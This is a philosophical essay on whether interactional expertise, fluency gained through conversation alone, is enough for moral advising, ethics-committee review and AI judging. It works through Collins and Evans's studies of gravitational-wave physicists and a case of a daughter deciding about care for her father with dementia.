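# Whether advising and judging in ethics require only interactional expertise

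## The question and the terms it uses

Interactional expertise is the ability to speak a field's language with understanding. A person gains it by spending a long time talking with the field's practitioners, without doing their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the idea at Cardiff University, mainly from studies of science. Their standard case is Collins, who can argue competently with physicists about technical points although he has never done any physics. They think people with interactional expertise can judge many technical questions as well as practitioners can.

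Whether the same holds in ethics is less clear. Someone may know very well how people argue about promises, duty and harm but never have had to break a promise to a parent. Can that person give good moral advice, or sit on a committee that approves or rejects medical research? The question used to seem slightly artificial, because nearly every adult has had to make some hard choices. Language models have not had to make such choices in lives of their own, but people now take their moral problems to them and developers use them to grade other models' answers, so the question has become practical.

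### Kinds of expertise

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, which people acquire by practising. A tennis player has contributory expertise in tennis. A coach who has never played, but has spent years among players and talks about the game as they do, has interactional expertise. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, placed interactional expertise between knowledge that people can state formally and bodily skill.

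In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) count practitioners as interactional experts too, because players can also talk about tennis. They keep the name "special interactional expert" for somebody like the coach, who can talk about the game but not play it. They also separate practising from understanding practice. Talking about serves will not teach anyone to serve, but it may teach someone what a good serve requires and when a player is right to risk one. Asking that person questions is the way to find out whether it has.

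Both kinds of expertise rest on tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do and say but have not written down and often could not. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, give the example of walking along a crowded pavement. People slow down, move sideways and let each other through at the right moments, but hardly anyone could state the rules. They say the only known way to pick up a group's tacit knowledge is to join in the life of the group, and that reading is not enough. Collins and Evans therefore ask how much time anyone who claims interactional expertise has spent in the group's conversation.

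In this way a newcomer picks up domain discrimination, an insider's sense of which claims and people in a field to take seriously. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a 2014 study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it professionally done and clearly written, but they all recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of achievement, and they considered arguments against relativity long out of date. A careful outsider who had only the text would have missed most of this. Priaulx and colleagues point out that a trained moral philosopher likewise knows when to take a particular article or author seriously.

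Ubiquitous expertise is a skill that nearly everyone in a society acquires by growing up in it, such as speaking the native language. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, holds that a skill's rarity does not affect whether it is an expertise. Fluent English is worth money in France, even though nobody in England gets credit for it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, groups understanding a society's moral code with speaking its native language, as something children start to learn at home.

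Some philosophers think this stretches the word "expertise" too far. David Archard, whom Priaulx and colleagues discuss at length, finds it odd to say that everyone is an expert in something. *Linguistic competence and expertise* (2013) argues against Collins that the term should be reserved for specialists. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Whatever we call an ordinary adult's moral competence, how people acquire it and whether an adviser needs anything more remain open questions.

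Collins's distinction is awkward to apply to ethics. In physics it is easy to tell who does the work and who only talks about it. What counts as practising ethics is disputed, but almost every adult does some of it. A person or a machine might still lack moral experience, which means having made moral choices, lived with their results and answered for them, rather than having only heard or read about this. People usually lack only part of this experience. An adviser may, for example, have made many hard choices but never had to look after a parent.

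### How Collins came to the idea

In the mid-1990s Collins began fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists, who were building instruments to detect faint ripples in space and time. For about ten years he went to most of their conferences and emailed friends in the field continually. Collins recalls that by the late 1990s he could talk physics with them fluently, though he had never built apparatus, done the calculations or helped to write a paper. He later passed an imitation game, a test in which physicists tried to tell his written answers from a colleague's. He named this ability interactional expertise, and the term first appeared in print in a 2002 paper with Evans. When Collins and Evans searched their old computer files, they found the idea in a 1996 book review about whether a machine needs a human-like body to be intelligent. Collins had argued there that an individual can learn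 a community's concepts through talk alone, without sharing its members' bodies or activities. But some members of the community must take part in the activity, because if nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn.

### Three roles and one family

In an invented case, a daughter looks after her father, who has dementia and has twice left the house at night. Some years ago, when he was well, she promised him that he would never have to live in a care home. She has cut her working hours and sleeps badly, and she asks whether she should move him into a care home.

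A moral adviser helps a person decide but leaves the decision to them. The adviser could be a friend, a hospital ethicist or a language model.

An ethics reviewer approves, rejects or asks for changes to a plan on ethical grounds. Suppose researchers want to study how people with dementia settle in after moving to a care home. A committee reviews their plan before they approach any families. Its members must consider, among other things, whether the study would trouble people who are already confused, and how anyone would notice that a participant wanted to stop.

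An AI judge is a model that scores or compares another model's outputs. Suppose the daughter has typed her question into a chatbot, and the developer has an AI judge rank two candidate answers. In one, the chatbot recommends the move and tells her the promise no longer binds her. In the other, it recommends nothing yet and asks what her father was afraid of when he asked for the promise.

Rankings like this can shape how a model behaves. According to Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026), a model first learns to predict the next word across a massive amount of text, and developers then steer it by setting it tasks and rewarding success. The reward can come from people who rank alternative answers, as Collins describes for ChatGPT, or from an AI judge that ranks them instead. Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude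 models, uses a written constitution of values when it ranks responses in training.

| Role | What it produces | Who decides afterwards | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Advice | The daughter | The daughter and her father |
| Ethics reviewer | A verdict on the research plan | After an approval, the family decides whether to take part | The participants, the researchers, and future patients who might have gained from the study |
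| AI judge | A score or a ranking | The developer, or an automatic training process | People who later bring similar questions to the model |

The adviser has the least power of the three. If the advice is poor, the daughter can ignore it or ask someone else. A committee that rejects the study takes an option away, and the family may never learn that it existed. An AI judge has no contact with the family. A single ranking hardly matters, but a slight bias toward confident recommendations will affect every comparison the judge makes. When the scores feed straight into training, they can take effect without anyone looking at them.

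People who advise or judge can also bring practical experience from another field. An adviser who once had to decide about her dying husband's treatment might draw on that when talking to the daughter. Collins and Evans use "referred expertise" for experience in one field that someone applies to judging another. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) give the typical case of a specialist in high-energy physics who brings technical knowledge to a gravitational-wave project. They hold that such a transfer succeeds only if the newcomer also has interactional expertise in the new field. By the same reasoning, the widow would need to learn how carers of people with dementia talk about their situation before her own experience was much use to them.

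### Judging and deciding

None of these roles includes making the daughter's decision. She is the one who would drive her father to the home, explain the move to her brother, and sit with her father when he asks to leave.

Collins met a similar division of labour in physics. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins doubted that work on a 40-metre prototype had told the physicists all they needed to know about noise in the full-sized machines. He argued fairly well, and Barish agreed that a different set-up could bring new noise, though he regarded that as a tedious engineering problem and no threat to the design. Yet Collins concluded, in a passage that Collins and Evans quote, that interactional expertise is in nearly every case "not a sufficient basis to make judgments of this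 sort". Barish was going to act on his judgement and had to take responsibility for it, while Collins's opinion had no practical consequences.

Collins and Evans stress that this reason is sociological, because it concerns the two men's positions and leaves open how well each understood the noise. Collins and colleagues conclude more generally that, in many circumstances, a purely interactional expert should not exercise the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. This rule leaves a question open in ethics, because having to answer for a choice may also teach a person something about choices of that kind. If it does, Barish's position and his understanding are harder to separate than the example suggests.

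Priaulx and colleagues draw a related distinction between expertise and authority. They argue that moral philosophers have been reluctant to be called experts because they take the title to mean a right to tell others what to do. Archard shares this worry but still wants philosophers to advise and "coach" other people, so that they come to see for themselves why one judgement is better than another. Such an adviser can know more than the daughter about some aspect of her problem without having any claim on her obedience.

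Having a stake in a question is different from having expertise on it. Collins and Evans discuss parents who saw signs of autism in a child soon after the MMR vaccination. Those parents had a vivid experience and a very large stake, but neither gave them any expertise on whether the vaccine was the cause. The daughter's stake is a reason for the decision to be hers, but it likewise gives her no knowledge of how fast her father's illness will progress. She has probably learned from years of looking after him what frightens him and what calms him down, and an adviser would do well to ask her about that.

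### Necessary and sufficient

Interactional expertise is necessary for a role if nobody can fill the role well without it. It is sufficient if someone who has it can fill the role well without contributory expertise, and in particular without moral experience. It can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If an adviser must be able to talk about dementia care as carers do, and must also have been through something comparable, then interactional expertise is necessary but not sufficient. An old friend who knows nothing about dementia might instead give excellent advice because she knows the daughter, in which case interactional expertise was not necessary.

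Whether interactional expertise is necessary and whether it is sufficient also call for different evidence. If someone who cannot speak the language of the field gives good advice, that counts against necessity. Poor advice from someone fluent counts against sufficiency only if a lack of experience caused it, since fluent people also give poor advice because they are hasty or want to please. A study in which experienced advisers did better on average would show that experience helps, but not that the role requires it. Much also depends on how good the advice or judgment has to be. A friend's advice may be good enough without being the best available, but one could reasonably ask more of a committee whose refusal a family cannot appeal.

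Both questions also depend on which field is meant. The daughter's case involves everyday morality and the care of people with dementia, and the committee's part of it also involves research. Priaulx and colleagues argue that moral expertise lies in the capacity to exercise moral judgement, and that being a moral philosopher is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They add that people acquire an ethics committee's tacit knowledge only by taking part in such a committee's work. That work is largely talk, and Collins and colleagues admit that they have not settled where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins for peer reviewers and committee members. A member who has reviewed two hundred studies has certainly practised reviewing, but may never have run a study, taken part in one, or had to decide whether a confused parent should join one.

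## Collins's argument that judging a field does not require practising it

If Collins is right, a committee member who has reviewed two hundred studies but never run one may still be an excellent judge of them. His argument, which comes from his work on science, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In any group, language and practice together create a way of life, including the concepts that members think with.
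2. One person can gain a full understanding of that way of life through the language alone, by spending enough time in conversation with the people who do the practising.
3. Judging work in the field draws on an understanding of the practice and does not need the ability to carry it out.
4. So someone who has never practised can judge the work as well as a practitioner can.

Critics have mostly attacked Collins's claim that talk alone can give someone a full understanding of a field. They have written less about his claim that judging a field requires only understanding it, though this matters at least as much for advisers and reviewers.

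### Understanding a practice through talk

In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) retells an example from the philosopher Peter Winch. Surgeons scrub before operating because they believe in germs. The scrubbing would look like an empty ritual to someone who lacked the concept, and the concept would make no sense in a hospital where surgeons still operated in dirty waistcoats. Yet most people who know what a germ is have never prepared for an operation. Learning the word in a society where surgeons scrub was enough for them to understand it.

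According to Collins and Evans's separation principle, a group needs both the language and the practice to create its way of life, but an individual can understand that way of life completely from the language alone. In their view, learning the language takes more than memorising statements, because newcomers also learn a good deal from how practitioners use words and what they leave unsaid.

The best support for the principle is the way specialists work together. A physicist who designs mirrors for a gravitational-wave detector may be unable to do the work of a colleague who analyses the data, but the two must coordinate. Each practises one speciality, or perhaps two, and knows the others mainly through talk. Collins concludes that an outsider who has learned the field's language may differ from any one insider by only one practical skill. This understates the gap, because the specialists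 all trained as physicists, so each has practised something close to what the others do, and the outsider has not.

### Madeleine and the dispute over the body

Collins and Evans also put forward a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become so fluent that no test involving language alone would distinguish them from a full practitioner. They offered it as a conjecture for others to try to refute. They admit that they did not really believe it when they began imitation games with blind people in 2007, and were surprised when it survived. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, because a person who fails may not have spent enough time among practitioners, and one who passes may have picked up some of the practice while learning the language.

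The first evidence for the hypothesis was the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not perform simple everyday tasks, but according to Sacks she had learned to speak fluently through long conversations with her carers. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Collins agreed with Lenat that a person can learn a language without a typical human body, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society.

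Dreyfus held that people cannot understand a practice unless they are accomplished at it. Collins argued that this committed Dreyfus to saying that no sports coach could be any good without having played at the highest level. Some good coaches never did, which is a serious difficulty for Dreyfus. The philosopher Evan Selinger had a better objection, which was that Madeleine did have a body, with several working senses and the ability to tell front from back. In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had proved less about the body than he had thought, but replied that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body. Dreyfus continued to hold that full understanding requires bodily engagement. In a 2016 paper with the same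 title, Collins argued that language is at least as important as bodily practice, and often more so.

By 2020 Collins had changed his mind about part of this, calling his earlier agreement with Lenat over-hasty. A cat may hear as much conversation as a baby does, but it never learns to speak. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, and human brains evolved along with human bodies. Computers do not start with such a brain. Collins and Evans also warn that Sacks is not a reliable source on how much Madeleine understood, because he was writing for another purpose.

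These revisions matter much more for machines than for people. A hospital ethicist who has never nursed a parent lacks a particular experience, like a coach who never played, but she still has a normal human body and brain. Collins points out that whether fluency requires a body is unrelated to whether it requires practice, since fluency might require some sort of body even if nobody needs to have played tennis to understand it.

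### Kinds of judging

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans present a "periodic table of expertises". Part of it covers the skills people use to judge others' expertise, and the three relevant here all require some grasp of the subject itself.

Technical connoisseurship is the ability to judge work that one cannot do. An architect who has never laid a tile can tell whether a bathroom wall has been tiled well. The summary *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* quotes the book's definition, "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself", and adds that connoisseurship depends on interactional expertise alone. This is the clearest case in which the book treats fluency as sufficient. But a practising architect also sees how the work turns out and hears from the client if the tiles fall off, so someone who had only talked with architects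 and tilers might not judge as well.

Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise that someone knows less than oneself. Collins and colleagues mention a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Seeing the mistake takes very little scientific knowledge. The skill works in only one direction, so a person who can spot that error may be unable to choose between two geneticists. The book also gives peer review as an example, which seems to assume that reviewers know at least as much as the people they review.

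Collins and colleagues now recognise two forms of referred expertise. One is the transfer of technical knowledge to a new field. The other, which they call referred discrimination, is knowing what scientists are like. Scientists often insist that their own approach is simple and that everyone else's will fail, and an experienced manager knows how far to discount such claims even in an unfamiliar science. The chair of an ethics committee may develop a similar skill after hearing many researchers describe their risks as minimal.

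Peer review is the nearest thing in science to the work of an ethics committee. In their 2015 paper, Collins and Evans write that peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible if the reviewers had no interactional expertise. That makes interactional expertise necessary for reviewing, but does not show that it is sufficient. Reviewers of scientific papers are normally scientists themselves, so they also have contributory expertise, and we cannot tell from their success whether they could review without it.

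Managers of large projects seem to be better evidence, though Collins and Evans are unsure how to classify them. Collins argues that managers such as Gary Sanders, who was project manager of LIGO and later of a telescope with a thirty-metre mirror, make sound practical decisions without doing any of the physical work they oversee. They may be relying on interactional expertise alone, or they may be drawing on practical experience in another science, in which case the example does not show that interactional expertise is enough. Managing also improves with practice, so a good manager has at least practised management.

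### Following an argument and answering for it

Collins's argument with Barry Barish about noise in LIGO shows how much a fluent outsider can do. In the part of the transcript that Collins and Evans reprint, Barish said that the 40-metre prototype could already detect movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity LIGO needed. Collins then interrupts the transcript and invites his readers to work out what he said next. He tells them that anyone who cannot has less interactional expertise than he has, even if the book has made them feel that they understand the physics.

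Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement that puts more light into the instrument. It had not, but LIGO would have to. He then asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that had never appeared in the prototype. Barish said "Of course", but this did not change his mind about the design.

Collins's question was a good one, and a reader with only a popular account of the detectors would probably not have thought of it. He relied on the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so he developed a practitioner's criticism well but did not find the weakness himself. When he later tried to use his own physics to work out some principles of data analysis, he got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

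In *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 book on the search for gravitational waves, Collins leaves such decisions to the scientists who have to act on them. He denies himself a right to decide, but he could still judge quite well.

Collins allows a possible exception. Suppose that strong gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. Physicists had already rejected some claims to have detected such waves, and the public would now have an interest in how firm that rejection was. Collins suspected that interactional expertise would carry more weight in a case like this. He and Evans explain that specialists tend to pass over doubts that make no difference to their own work, and that a fluent outsider could point out those doubts to whoever had to decide about public safety, even though the waves would be no more likely to exist than before. Concern for the public would not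 be a substitute for the outsider's fluency.

Research ethics looks more like the power-line case than like an argument about noise. The people with dementia who may join the care-home study are not researchers, and the researchers may be used to risks that would worry a family. So Collins's reservation is no reason to leave ethical review to researchers. It does mean that a reviewer's authority must come from something other than fluency, such as appointment by a body that is accountable for the committee's decisions.

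### The paper that physicists ignored

The fringe-paper study is Collins's closest look at how insiders judge. In late 2010 a physicist whom he calls John Clapham sent him a published paper arguing that LIGO and similar detectors could never work, because their light travels through a vacuum. Collins could find nothing wrong with the paper, but he guessed that specialists would ignore it. He sent it with a questionnaire to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists, and ten replied, most of them very senior.

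In *Rejecting knowledge claims*, Collins reports that none of the ten had heard of the paper or intended to study it further. Two knew of the journal and one knew of the author. Only two would ask anyone else's opinion. One senior theorist rejected the paper on purely technical grounds, because it contradicted calculations he had made some years before. Collins notes that those calculations rested on the assumptions Clapham was challenging.

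Collins then listed the grounds for ignoring the paper. All but one came from the physicists' replies. He added the other, about training, based on his own knowledge of how science works. He also asked which of these grounds he could have used himself, having studied these physicists since 1972.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | Could Collins have used it? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention to other work | No |
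| Tacit aspects of the style | No |
| They had never heard of the journal | No, because he did not know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of |
| They had never heard of the author | No, for a similar reason |
| They had never come across this article or similar ones by the author | No, for a similar reason |
| The author had little record of scientific accomplishment | No, because he had no sense of what a good record looks like |
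| The paper and the journal kept to a small circle of authors who cited themselves and one another | Hardly, since he cited himself about as often |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, and physicists considered such attacks long out of date | Yes |

Collins and Thorne call these criteria almost entirely tacit. Someone could count self-citations, but only an insider would know how many are too many. Physicists learn this from one another, largely in conversation.

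The result poses a difficulty for the strong interactional hypothesis. Collins's fluency was of some use, since he predicted the verdict correctly. But although he had passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, he could use only one of the eight grounds with any confidence. Collins and Thorne acknowledge this limit. They imagine placing a language model among the physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did, and conclude that the model and Collins would both still lack "an apprenticeship in physics as a whole".

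Apprentice physicists talk a great deal about physics, but they also solve problems, run experiments and make mistakes. Collins and Thorne attribute what he missed to a lack of socialisation. That explanation would keep the separation principle intact, because more talk with more kinds of physicist could in theory fill the gap. Someone who thinks practice is essential could instead attribute the gap to his lack of practical experience. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because all ten physicists had both the socialisation and the practical experience.

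It also measures only whether an outsider agrees with the insiders. Collins acknowledges that Clapham's physics may be right, and two of the physicists mentioned the risk of overlooking a real discovery. They accepted that risk because nobody has time to read everything. An ethics committee has less excuse for taking it, since the committee has to read every plan it receives. It should not reject a plan because nobody has heard of the applicant.

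### Whether another physicist would referee better

*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of *Rethinking Expertise*, rejects the book's view of peer review. The reviewer would rather have a technical paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist fluent enough to pass an imitation game, because a physicist's mathematics and experience with instruments and data should count for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists consider important. The review also objects that the imitation game excluded mathematical questions on the grounds that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to the work.

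The fringe-paper study gives some evidence against this. A very experienced physicist from another field read an early draft and looked Clapham up online. He saw "no obvious red flags", and doubted that even an experimental physicist from a different speciality could have judged the matter from what he found. Collins, a sociologist, had correctly guessed that the specialists would dismiss the paper.

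But the physicist who searched the internet was looking for signs that the author was unreliable, whereas a referee works through the argument, checks the calculations and asks whether the data support the conclusion. The reviewer is very probably right about refereeing, because a sociologist who cannot do the calculations cannot find a mistake in them, however well he knows which mistakes the specialists worry about.

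Collins thinks an interactional expert like himself is more likely than a half-trained graduate student to recognise which problems matter in the field, though perhaps not to recognise a good solution. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) cites this remark with approval. Refereeing includes recognising both important problems and good solutions, and each candidate is better at one of these tasks. Collins's remark suggests that the physicist from another field would make the better referee after some months of talking to the specialists. A direct test would give both candidates the same papers, some sound, some with calculation errors and some competent but pointless, and compare what they caught.

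Similarly, an ethics reviewer may be able to judge one part of a study but not another. A member of the dementia committee who has never designed a study may see at once that the plan gives confused participants no way to show that they want to stop, but may not notice that the study is too small to answer its question and so would trouble participants for nothing. A statistician who knows nothing about dementia might well notice the second problem and miss the first.

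### How much immersion counts

In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argue that Collins and Evans apply their own idea too restrictively. They prefer an early definition from 2002, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with specialists and analyse their field sociologically. A looser standard would let more people take part in scientific decisions, including members of affected communities. Plaisance's research group, the University of Waterloo's CoLab, adds in *Interactional Expertise* that failing to sound like a traditional expert can be an advantage, because it can help make knowledge more objective.

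Collins and Evans reply that the 2002 definition described what a sociologist needs in order to study scientists, and that it should not be used to decide who may contribute to the science. They worry about "interactional expertise lite", a version so easy to claim that anyone with a strong opinion would qualify. To set a lower limit, they suggest asking how long the person has spent among the specialists and whether he or she could pass an imitation game, even an imagined one. The person should also be able to tell credible publications from the rest without an explanation, and the definition used must be able to exclude someone.

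Ten years before Plaisance and Kennedy, Selinger and Mix (2004) made the opposite complaint, that Collins's category was too loose. They objected in *On interactional expertise* that Collins treated activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent, and so weakened an idea that could have been more rigorous.

Goddiksen, another critic, asked in 2014 whether a beginner needs contact with leading practitioners. Students learn much of a science from teaching assistants, exercises and published papers, and Goddiksen saw no reason in principle why reading alone could not give them basic interactional expertise. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accept that students can learn many technical tricks this way, including some that nobody has written down. But they argue that a group's shared sense of what is relevant exists only in the life of the group, so a student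 who can solve every problem in the textbook may still not know which problems are worth solving.

Even a simple technical fact can escape a reader. Collins and Thorne describe scientists who tried to build an early laser from circuit diagrams. They put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and the laser did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which was essential, though a builder could follow the habit without knowing why. The explanation appeared in the literature only later.

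Reading without immersion can also do serious harm. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, President of South Africa, told his parliament that many scientific papers described the drug AZT as dangerous, and urged members to look them up on the internet. The papers existed, but Collins notes that by then mainstream scientists hardly disagreed about giving pregnant women short courses of such drugs to protect their babies from HIV. Mbeki decided against distributing them. Someone who knew the researchers could have told him that the controversy was over.

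Collins and Evans have the stronger argument about judging technical claims. But Plaisance and Kennedy also ask who should take part in decisions, and on that question the two sides are closer than they seem. Collins and Evans agree that some decisions need more people without formal qualifications, and they think most such people bring contributory expertise of their own. After the Chernobyl accident, for instance, government scientists needed what sheep farmers in Cumbria knew about managing their flocks. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to use that knowledge, but the farmers did not have to learn to talk like physicists. By the same reasoning, the researchers on the dementia committee should be able to understand a carer, who need not sound like a researcher.

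### Judging as well as a practitioner

When Collins says that a fluent person has "the same" practical judgement as a practitioner, he means that a questioner in an imitation game could not tell their answers apart, however hard the questions were. This tests agreement with practitioners, so someone could pass while sharing all their mistakes. The questioner also chooses the questions, whereas an adviser or a reviewer often has to notice what nobody has asked about.

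In gravitational-wave physics, agreement with the specialists is a reasonable standard, because no one else is likely to know better. It works less well where there is no agreed group of specialists. A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist argues that the book's account of expertise in general suits a problem that clearly belongs to one speciality, but not one that several specialities contest. The daughter's question about her father involves doctors, carers, her brother and perhaps moral philosophers. An adviser might be able to talk fluently with all of them and still have to decide whom to believe.

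Collins has made it hard to maintain that people must have practised something to judge it. He argues that no two people have had quite the same experiences, so if understanding depended on sharing them, we would all be isolated from one another and language would have little use. Anyone who thinks an adviser must have been through something similar therefore has to explain what the experience adds that talk could not.

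Collins doubts that fluency allows anyone to imagine what it is like to give birth or to suffer torture, though he thinks a sufficiently fluent person could still answer questions about such things correctly. People can also learn about an experience through talk only if those who have had it talk about it. Soldiers, he says, seem reluctant to describe the worst of war to those who were not there, and much of what young people hear about it is jingoistic, so a person might listen for years and get a false idea of it. Similarly, if people caring for a parent seldom admit how often they are angry with that parent, an adviser who knows their lives only from what they say will not realise how common this anger is.

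## What moral experience could add to advice and judgement

Collins's argument relies on people who can advise without having practised, like the coach who has never played, and such people are hard to find in ethics. Anyone old enough to advise the daughter has made promises and broken some, told lies and seen what came of it, and let one person down to help another. This includes philosophers, who keep making promises during the years they spend writing about them.

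This makes the separation principle, Collins's claim that someone can understand a practice from its language alone, hard to test in ethics. If a hospital ethicist gives good advice, the reason may be her fluency or the life she has led. Studying how people learn morality does not help either, since children learn the word "promise" while making and breaking promises. In practice we can only compare people who have had a particular experience, such as looking after a confused parent, with people who have not.

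The word "experience" is also ambiguous. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, separates the kind that people put on a résumé, such as five years of babysitting, from what she calls impressions, in which the world seems to someone to be a certain way. For example, someone who sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park may have the impression that the act is cruel. The first kind tends to make people better at an activity, while an impression directly supports a belief. Moral experience, in the sense of having made choices and lived with them, is mostly the first kind, though it includes many impressions.

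McGrath asks what a person would have to practise to become better at morality. Aristotle's answer was acting virtuously. McGrath finds writing an ethics advice column or teaching moral philosophy less convincing as answers, because they seem to her to show mainly that someone is good at writing columns or teaching philosophy. Similarly, reviewing two hundred studies may show mainly that a committee member is good at reviewing studies.

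### Who is a moral expert

In the middle of the twentieth century, many leading philosophers denied that they had any moral advice to give as philosophers. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). Someone who wonders whether to eat meat needs to know how much animals suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and what a vegetarian diet would do to human health and the world's food supply. They must then combine these facts with a moral view and make sure that a liking for meat does not bias their answer. Singer argued that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have plenty of time, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than people who do not. None of these steps requires having lived through the problem.

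Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that being good is not simple, even if honesty may be. Caring about both honesty and charity does not settle whether you should tell a wealthy man that he has overpaid you or give the extra money to famine relief.

In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) quotes another remark of Broad's, that ethical theory can no more teach us to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight can teach us to play golf well. Broad may be right, but an adviser is more like a golf coach than a player.

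Archard objects to Singer that moral philosophers build on common-sense morality, the maxims that ordinary people know and use every day. They therefore have no moral knowledge that others lack, and by Archard's definition an expert must have some. Priaulx and colleagues accept his premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Philosophers and laypeople both make moral judgements all the time, using tacit knowledge they picked up by living among other people. Both therefore have a ubiquitous moral expertise, though this does not make everyone's judgements equally good.

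Members of ethics committees can also have specialist moral expertise. Philosophers can check whether an argument is consistent and work out what a theory implies. But Priaulx and colleagues hold that expertise in deciding consists in knowing how to apply theory to the issue at hand, which is different from knowing a great deal of theory.

Priaulx and colleagues are right that Archard's conclusion depends on his definition. But their comparison with speaking English obscures the question about experience, because anyone who speaks English well has practised speaking it. Someone could in principle talk well about keeping promises without ever having kept one, and they do not say whether that person would have the ubiquitous expertise that everyone else has.

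Archard also thought that moral philosophers on the whole doubt their own expertise. A later survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries suggests otherwise. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, report that a large majority believed in moral expertise. Almost 40% said philosophers have better analytical skills in moral matters, and almost half said they have both those skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases. The respondents disagreed about what a moral expert is, and they were judging their own profession.

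Some of the disagreement arises because people have different abilities in mind. Driver (2014), in *Moral Expertise*, argues that someone may be an expert in acting well but not in judging what is right or in analysing the nature of morality. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, illustrates this with language. A fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are all experts in English, but any of them may lack the others' abilities.

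A good adviser therefore need not be a model of good behaviour, but may still need moral experience. People who often do what they know to be wrong have plenty of that experience, so how well professional ethicists behave does not show whether an inexperienced person could advise.

Anyone who thinks advisers need moral experience has to say what it contributes. It might help them notice what matters, tell them what it is like to live through an outcome, show them why an act is wrong, or give them the standing to speak. The experience might also come from having to answer for the result.

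### Noticing what matters in a case

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle observed that young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise. Practical wisdom includes seeing what a particular situation calls for, which he thought came only with years of experience. He also thought that people become good by doing good things. McGrath explains one way this could improve judgement: virtuous people come to take pleasure in acting well, and the pleasure helps them recognise the right act next time.

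Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with Collins about Madeleine, developed a modern version with his brother Stuart in 1991. As Bina and colleagues summarise it, a child begins with a simple rule, such as never lying, and then learns exceptions, for instance when the truth might get somebody seriously hurt. With enough practice, the child stops needing the rule. An expert sees what to do in familiar situations without working it out, and goes back to principles only in new ones.

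If this is right, an adviser who has nursed a confused parent will notice different things in the daughter's story. She might ask at once whether the father is calmer in the mornings, or realise from the way the daughter talks about her promise that she has already half decided to break it. A well-read adviser would understand these things if somebody pointed them out, but might not think of them. Imitation games would not reveal this difference, because someone else asks the questions. This makes the ability to notice such things the best reason to want an adviser with experience.

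But practice also trains people to see what those around them already see. Singer pointed out that unless society's moral code were perfect, a good person could not live by it without thinking. Bina and colleagues add that a person one generation admires for virtue may seem harmful or disrespectful to the next. A nurse who has locked the ward doors every night for twenty years may no longer notice that locking them needs a reason, while a newcomer might ask why on the first evening. Practice also works best where people can tell whether they have succeeded. A chess player can tell from the result of the game, but in ethics people disagree about what counts as success, so a confident adviser could repeat the same mistake for years.

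People with this skill may also be unable to explain what they see. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Julie, who is honest, caring and kind and reliably does the right thing. If someone presses her for a reason, she may shrug and say that it would be unkind not to help. Bina and colleagues suggest that people like Julie can guide others by example. The daughter would learn something if she had watched Julie look after her own parents, but Julie could not help her much in a conversation.

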